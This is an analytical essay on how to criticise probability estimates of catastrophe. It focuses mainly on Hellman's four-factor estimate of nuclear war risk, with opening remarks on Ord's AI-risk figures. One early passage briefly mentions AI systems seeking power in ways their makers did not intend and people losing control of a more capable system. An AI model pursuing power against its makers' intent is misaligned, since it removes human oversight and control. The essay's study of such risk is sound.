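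Ord bases his 10 per cent estimate of the risk from AI partly on what he calls the overall view of experts, that there is about a one in two chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within the century. His estimate then implies a one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives.

Masrani objects to Ord's one in two. He imagines replying to Ord that he is an expert too and puts the chance at 0.00001 per cent, and says nobody could learn anything from such an exchange. He is right that a bare number is not an argument. But the two estimates are no longer equally good, because they lead to different expectations about how fast AI will improve. Since Ord's book appeared, AI has repeatedly done better on tests than most forecasters expected. That is strong evidence against 0.00001 per cent and no evidence against one in two. A reader who now raises the one in two to 90 per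 cent and keeps the one in five gets a total of 18 per cent.

A critic can also find mistakes in how someone combines the factors. In his post on overconfidence, Alexander took three figures from a survey of leading AI researchers and multiplied them:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.035

The first is the chance of human-level AI within a century, and the second the chance that superintelligence follows. But by his own description, the third is the chance of an existential catastrophe given human-level AI, not given superintelligence. It already accounts for the possibility that superintelligence never arrives, so the 0.5 should not be in the product. Removing it doubles the risk implied by the researchers' figures to 7 per cent.

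Specific criticism has also improved the forecasting surveys. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announces a newer panel of AI experts, says titotal found an error in how the institute framed one of its questions. The institute revised its report.

Ord's one-in-five estimate is much harder to criticise. Past frequencies don't help, there is no theory to derive it from, and the tournament's participants could not persuade one another on such questions. A critic can ask him to split it into smaller steps, as Carlsmith did with his own estimate, and some of those steps may be easier to test. For example, researchers can study whether today's AI systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend. They cannot yet observe whether people would regain control of a system far more capable than themselves, so at least one factor will still rest on judgement.

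## Testing one calculation factor by factor: Hellman's estimate of nuclear war

Ord published his one in five as a single number, which gives critics little to examine. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, split his estimate of the risk of nuclear war into four factors and gave a reason for each. He published it as *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* in an American engineering society's magazine in March 2008. Some of his factors come from history and others are guesses, so the estimate is useful for trying out tests that apply to any Fermi calculation.

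### The four factors

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hellman's handout for students, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), explains his estimate of how likely deterrence is to fail in a given year. He considered only one way it could fail, a crisis over Cuba like that of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles on the island.

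| Factor, given the earlier ones | Value | Product so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | 6% |
| It does start one | 1/3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

Over a life of 78 years, this gives a risk of between 1.5 per cent and about one in three. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a later book chapter, Hellman says his 2008 range for the third factor was 1 to 50 per cent. This is probably a slip, because only 10 to 50 per cent gives the totals he published, and a news article from the time, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), also gives 10 to 50 per cent.

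In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) suggest what to look for in such an estimate. They reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and judged the methods by how rigorous they are, how well they handle uncertainty, whether researchers with little money can use them, and how useful the results are for communication and policy. No method was best on every criterion. They also found that people who study existential risk often cite badly executed estimates when better ones exist, so knowing which method someone used is not enough to judge an estimate.

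Hellman's estimate took little work to make and is easy to communicate, since one person made it and anyone can follow it. We have to go through the factors to judge its rigour and its treatment of uncertainty.

### Whether each factor could turn out wrong

A factor can turn out wrong only if people could agree on whether the event it describes happened. They could easily agree on whether someone had used a nuclear weapon. "Full-scale nuclear war" is vaguer, and Hellman uses it interchangeably with "nuclear war" in his later chapter, although he notes that a nuclear war could stay limited.

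The first factor fails because Hellman gives no rule for deciding which events count. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis over Cuba: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threats in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe in the 2000s. Someone else might add the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which Hellman says helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to offer Cuba missiles.

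As it happens, this makes no difference to the answer. One of his three events led to a major crisis, so the first two factors are

3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50

If Hellman had counted four events, the two factors would have been 4/50 and 1/4, and their product would still have been 1/50. The number of events cancels out, so the result rests on a single observation, one major crisis in 50 years. Splitting the question here added no evidence. In his later chapter, he merges the two factors because, he argues, fewer numbers leave less room for error and "unconscious bias".

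The merged factor can be tested, but only slowly. If the true rate is 2 per cent a year, there is a 36 per cent chance of getting through the next 50 years without another such crisis, so even that outcome would be weak evidence against the rate. The last two factors are harder to test, because checking them would require living through several more crises.

### The evidence behind each factor

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who study how governments use uncertain science, proposed rating each number for its "pedigree", meaning how people arrived at it. On their scale for data, experimental results rank highest, followed by historical or field data, calculated values, educated guesses, and uneducated guesses.

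Hellman's crisis rate comes from historical data, so it gets the second-highest rating, but that data includes only one crisis. A single event in 50 years is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any true rate from about 0.05 to 11 per cent a year. Hellman wrote that one could also argue for 1 or 4 per cent, a far narrower range.

The third factor is an educated guess based on what American leaders said about 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared he would not live another week. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the odds at about 1 per cent, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

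These statements suggest a range of 1 to 50 per cent. Hellman raised the lower end to 10 because Bundy and Dillon had not known how dangerous the situation was. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. That is a good reason to raise Bundy's figure. But Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes either, so the same reasoning would raise his figure too, yet Hellman left the top of the range at 50. The four men were also talking about the same crisis, so their opinions are not four independent pieces of evidence.

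The fourth factor belongs near the bottom of the scale. No country has used a nuclear weapon against another that could retaliate in kind, and Hellman says he based this range on how people behave in a crisis. He later suggested using the results of war games. In 2018 the general in charge of American nuclear forces described one that ended in global nuclear war. If the military published more of these results, researchers could at least see how often escalation stops, although officers in a game may take risks they would avoid in reality.

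A low rating is a reason to use a wider range, but it doesn't show that a number is too high or too low. Hellman gave the fourth factor the same range as the third, even though he had much more evidence for the third.

### Whether the factors are conditional

Hellman says in a footnote that his probabilities are conditional, and for the most part they are. He based the third factor on a crisis already under way. For the fourth, he considered the first use of a nuclear weapon in a confrontation between the United States and Russia, which he thought was more likely than an attack by terrorists to lead to full-scale war.

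However, Kennedy may have been talking about full-scale war. During the crisis he told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, which suggests that he feared an attack on the city. If so, his odds already cover the last two factors, and the risk is 2 per cent times a third to a half, or roughly 0.7 to 1 per cent a year. Hellman knew this, but included the fourth factor anyway "to avoid being seen as alarmist". In his later chapter he stopped choosing cautious numbers and tried to be as accurate as possible. This is better because readers cannot correct for caution unless they know how much went into each factor.

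The last two factors also probably rise and fall together. Leaders reckless enough to use one nuclear weapon may be more likely to use hundreds. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be 10 or 50 per cent. If they are independent, their product averages 9 per cent, which gives a risk of 0.18 per cent a year. If they are always both high or both low, their product averages 13 per cent and the risk is 0.26 per cent a year. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

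### Hidden steps and missing routes

Multifoliaterose's worry about hidden conjunctions applies to some of Hellman's later reasoning. Hellman estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that one of the submarines would have fired its nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member, the captain ordered his men to arm it and another officer talked him out of using it, so one of the two wanted to fire. If each officer had an even chance of wanting to fire and both had to agree, the probability would be 25 per cent. But if a third officer also had to agree, it would be 12.5 per cent.

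The third factor also covers several routes to nuclear use. The Americans might have invaded Cuba and met nuclear weapons there, which McNamara later thought almost certain if they had invaded. On the same day as the submarine incident, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and the United States sent fighters armed with nuclear missiles to protect it, but the two groups never met. Suppose the chance of an invasion was 20 per cent, the chance of a nuclear response to it 80 per cent, and the chance of nuclear use over the spy plane 5 per cent. These three numbers are invented. With Hellman's 25 per cent for the submarine, the chance of at least one nuclear use is

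1 − 0.75 × 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.40

With 12.5 per cent for the submarine, the total is 30 per cent. Both results fall within Hellman's range, and only much lower guesses about all three routes would bring the total down to Bundy's 1 per cent.

Hellman called his estimate a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba. But that omission guarantees a lower bound only if the factors for crises that do involve Cuba are not too high. With Bundy's 1 per cent for nuclear use and 10 per cent for escalation, the risk would be 0.002 per cent a year, a tenth of Hellman's lower bound.

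The crisis rate has a related problem. In his later chapter, Hellman counts one major crisis worldwide in 66 years, or 1.5 per cent a year. That is lower than the 2 per cent he had given for Cuba alone, because the only major crisis he counts is the Cuban one. If we pick a place because a crisis happened there, the rate we calculate for it will usually be too high, much as the option with the highest estimate is usually overrated. So it is better to treat the 2 per cent as a rate for the whole world, and adding other places would not raise it much.

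Smaller crises could still add substantially to the risk. Hellman lists six since 2001, including the Russian invasion of Georgia in 2008 and the conflict in Ukraine from 2014. If there are six in 20 years and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war, a figure invented for illustration, they add 0.15 per cent a year, which is more than the bottom of his range. He was therefore right that the routes to war that his estimate omits matter, although they do not make his total a lower bound.

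### The factor that matters most

The table shows how much each factor can change the answer. The baseline uses a crisis rate of 2 per cent and a value of 22 per cent for each of the last two factors, which is the middle of Hellman's range on a logarithmic scale. This gives a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Each row varies one factor.

| Factor | Range | Risk of full-scale war per year |
|---|---|---|
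| Crisis rate, as Hellman allowed | 1% to 4% | 0.05% to 0.2% |
| Crisis rate, given one crisis in 50 years | 0.05% to 11% | 0.0025% to 0.55% |
| Nuclear use, Hellman's range | 10% to 50% | 0.045% to 0.22% |
| Nuclear use, including Bundy's figure | 1% to 50% | 0.0045% to 0.22% |
| Escalation to full-scale war | 10% to 50% | 0.045% to 0.22% |

The crisis rate is the best-supported factor but contributes the most uncertainty. Hellman's published range leaves out that uncertainty because he used a point estimate for the rate. Critics are likely to attack the last two factors, which look the most like guesswork, but questioning the first two could change the answer more.

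The crisis rate is also the factor whose estimate researchers have the best chance of improving, by studying smaller crises as engineers studied near misses at reactors. Hellman later suggested concentrating on how often major crises occur and how to prevent them. This would avoid the objection that he was estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

### Whether the answer changes a decision

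In *How Should We Critique Research?*, the writer Gwern argues that any study is open to so many criticisms that people need a way to choose between them. He proposes weighing each criticism by the probability that it would change a decision based on the research. An estimate that is twice the true value may be useless for one purpose but good enough for another.

Hellman proposed much the same test for his critics, asking whether their estimates differed from his enough to change the conclusion. In a 2008 article, he compared the risk of nuclear war with that of living next to nuclear power plants, each with a less than one in a million chance of catastrophic failure per year. On that basis, his estimate equals the risk from 200 to 5,000 plants. Even if the true risk were a hundred times lower than the bottom of his range, it would still equal that of two plants.

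The figure for the plants is a design goal, though, and is well below the level at which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution about calculated risks. If we count Fukushima as one catastrophic failure in about 15,000 reactor-years, Hellman's range equals the risk from only 3 to 75 plants. This weakens his comparison, but most people would still find the risk unacceptable, especially as a nuclear war would kill far more people than a plant failure would.

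Hellman mainly wanted scientists to study the risk in depth. Suppose a full-scale war would kill a billion people. At 0.02 per cent a year, the bottom of his range, that is an average of 200,000 deaths a year, so a study that led to a 1 per cent reduction in the risk would save an average of 2,000 lives a year. The case for a study therefore holds across his whole range, and most of the criticisms above do not affect it.

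They matter a great deal to a decision about giving up nuclear deterrence. A policy might halve the risk of nuclear war but add a 2 per cent chance each year of a conventional war that kills ten million people, or 200,000 deaths a year on average. It would prevent an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from nuclear war at the top of Hellman's range, which makes it clearly worthwhile, but only 100,000 at the bottom, where it would do more harm than good. Hellman asked in 2008 how anyone could reject the alternatives to deterrence as too risky without knowing the risk of deterrence. By the same reasoning, nobody can recommend an alternative without estimating its risks too.

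People who want to prevent human extinction also need to know how likely a full-scale nuclear war is to cause it, which Hellman did not estimate. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, argues that anyone who estimates the probability of a global catastrophe has to take its severity into account. In a passage reproduced in a LessWrong post about his paper, Hellman compared nuclear war with an asteroid that could destroy humanity, which has a probability of about one in 100 million per year, and called the cost of such an event infinite from our perspective. But most of humanity might survive a nuclear war.

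Hellman's range implies a 2 to 39 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent over the same period. The two estimates are compatible if the chance that such a war causes an existential catastrophe is between 0.25 and 5 per cent. So someone can accept Hellman's estimate and still think that nuclear war poses a small existential risk.

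### Whether other calculations agree

In his later chapter Hellman used a different method to estimate the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. He chose the power of ten between a rate he considered too high, 10 per cent, and one he considered too low, 0.1 per cent. He argued that 10 per cent is too high because the world has survived 66 years of deterrence. This is convincing, since the chance of surviving that long at 10 per cent a year would be about one in 1,000. At 0.1 per cent, deterrence could probably continue for about 1,000 years, but one major crisis every 66 years would mean 15 in that time, and he thought at least one would probably lead to nuclear war.

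Lewis and colleagues criticised Rasmussen's team for a similar step in the control-rod calculation. Hellman's version also implies a surprisingly high chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war. If major crises happen at a rate of 1.5 per cent a year and are the main cause of nuclear wars, a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war means that two in three crises end in one, which is worse than Kennedy's odds. Hellman said that 1 per cent could mean anything from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent, but even a third of a per cent implies that more than one crisis in five ends in nuclear war.

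The new range overlaps with the 2008 range only between about 0.33 and 0.5 per cent. Even this agreement is weak evidence, because both calculations depend on Hellman's view of how dangerous the 1962 crisis was. On his blog page *Don't Worry*, Sandberg recommends setting several independent limits on a risk when a mistake in any one analysis could be more likely than the disaster. Hellman's upper limit of 10 per cent, unlike his lower limit, is independent because it comes only from the number of years without a nuclear war.

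*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) covers a route to nuclear war that Hellman's calculation left out. It uses fault trees to model how a false alarm could make American or Russian leaders believe that the other side had attacked and launch their own missiles in response. Under normal conditions, leaders decide whether to launch only if officers have high confidence in the warning. In a crisis, a signal from one sensor system is enough, and if officers lose a sensor and presume it was attacked, they treat the loss as another such signal.

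An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose sensors give ten false signals a year. In calm periods, a signal reaches the leader only if a second system agrees, which happens for one false signal in 10,000, so the leader gets about one false alarm every 1,000 years. Suppose also that a two-week crisis occurs every 50 years, and that one system is enough during a crisis. Crises take up less than a thousandth of the time, but they add about 7.7 false alarms every 1,000 years. An estimate that assumed two systems always have to agree would miss most of the false alarms.

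An estimate from this model can't confirm Hellman's, because the two cover different routes to nuclear war and should be added together. They also aren't fully independent, since both depend on how often major crises occur, and a mistake about that would push both in the same direction.

The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) supports the form of Hellman's calculation. The Academies, which advise the American government on science, write that analysts can compute the probability of a scenario as a series of conditional probabilities, which capture how the events depend on one another. They add that analysts can use the same logic to update their beliefs on new information, while allowing for false alarms and missed warnings. These points support multiplying the factors, but don't establish whether anyone has good values for them.

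Scouras is more cautious in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the book that contains Hellman's later estimate. He compares historical case studies, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and the theory of complex systems, and concludes that none is "a silver bullet". He wants analysts to combine them. For Hellman's estimate, this could mean asking historians about the crisis rate and asking war-game organisers about escalation.

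### Whether he would have published a low answer

Hellman already believed that the risk was high when he made his estimate. More than twenty years earlier, *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* had warned that humanity was drifting towards catastrophe. If his calculation had given one in ten million a year, he might have looked for a mistake or decided that it was not worth publishing. Anyone with strong views on the subject, including someone who believes that deterrence is safe, might do the same with a result that contradicted those views.

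Hellman's choices in 2008 did not all push his estimate of the risk in the same direction. He raised it by setting aside Bundy's figure of 1 per cent, and lowered it by adding a fourth factor that Kennedy's odds may already have covered. He also considered that leaders might have learned from the 1962 crisis and that later events suggested they had not, and assumed that these cancelled out. This is some evidence against a consistent slant.

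Hellman's later estimates have all been higher. One was 1 per cent a year. Then, in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) wrote that humanity had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years and would now be playing it once a year for as long as the war in Ukraine continued. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk would have risen from about 1 to 17 per cent a year. The war went on for at least three more years without any use of nuclear weapons. At 17 per cent a year, there was a 58 per cent chance of three such years, so they are hardly evidence against him. But readers have more reason to suspect a slant than in 2008, because he no longer chose cautious numbers to offset his other choices.

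A better safeguard is to have other people make the calculation, and to have them commit to publishing the result before anyone knows what it is. Hellman asked for something close to this in 2008, when he called for in-depth studies that would first determine whether society was right to do nothing. According to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which published the book, his proposal led to a study ordered by Congress. Baum warned that better analyses of such risks will require large investments. Rasmussen's team needed three years even with records of equipment failures to work from.
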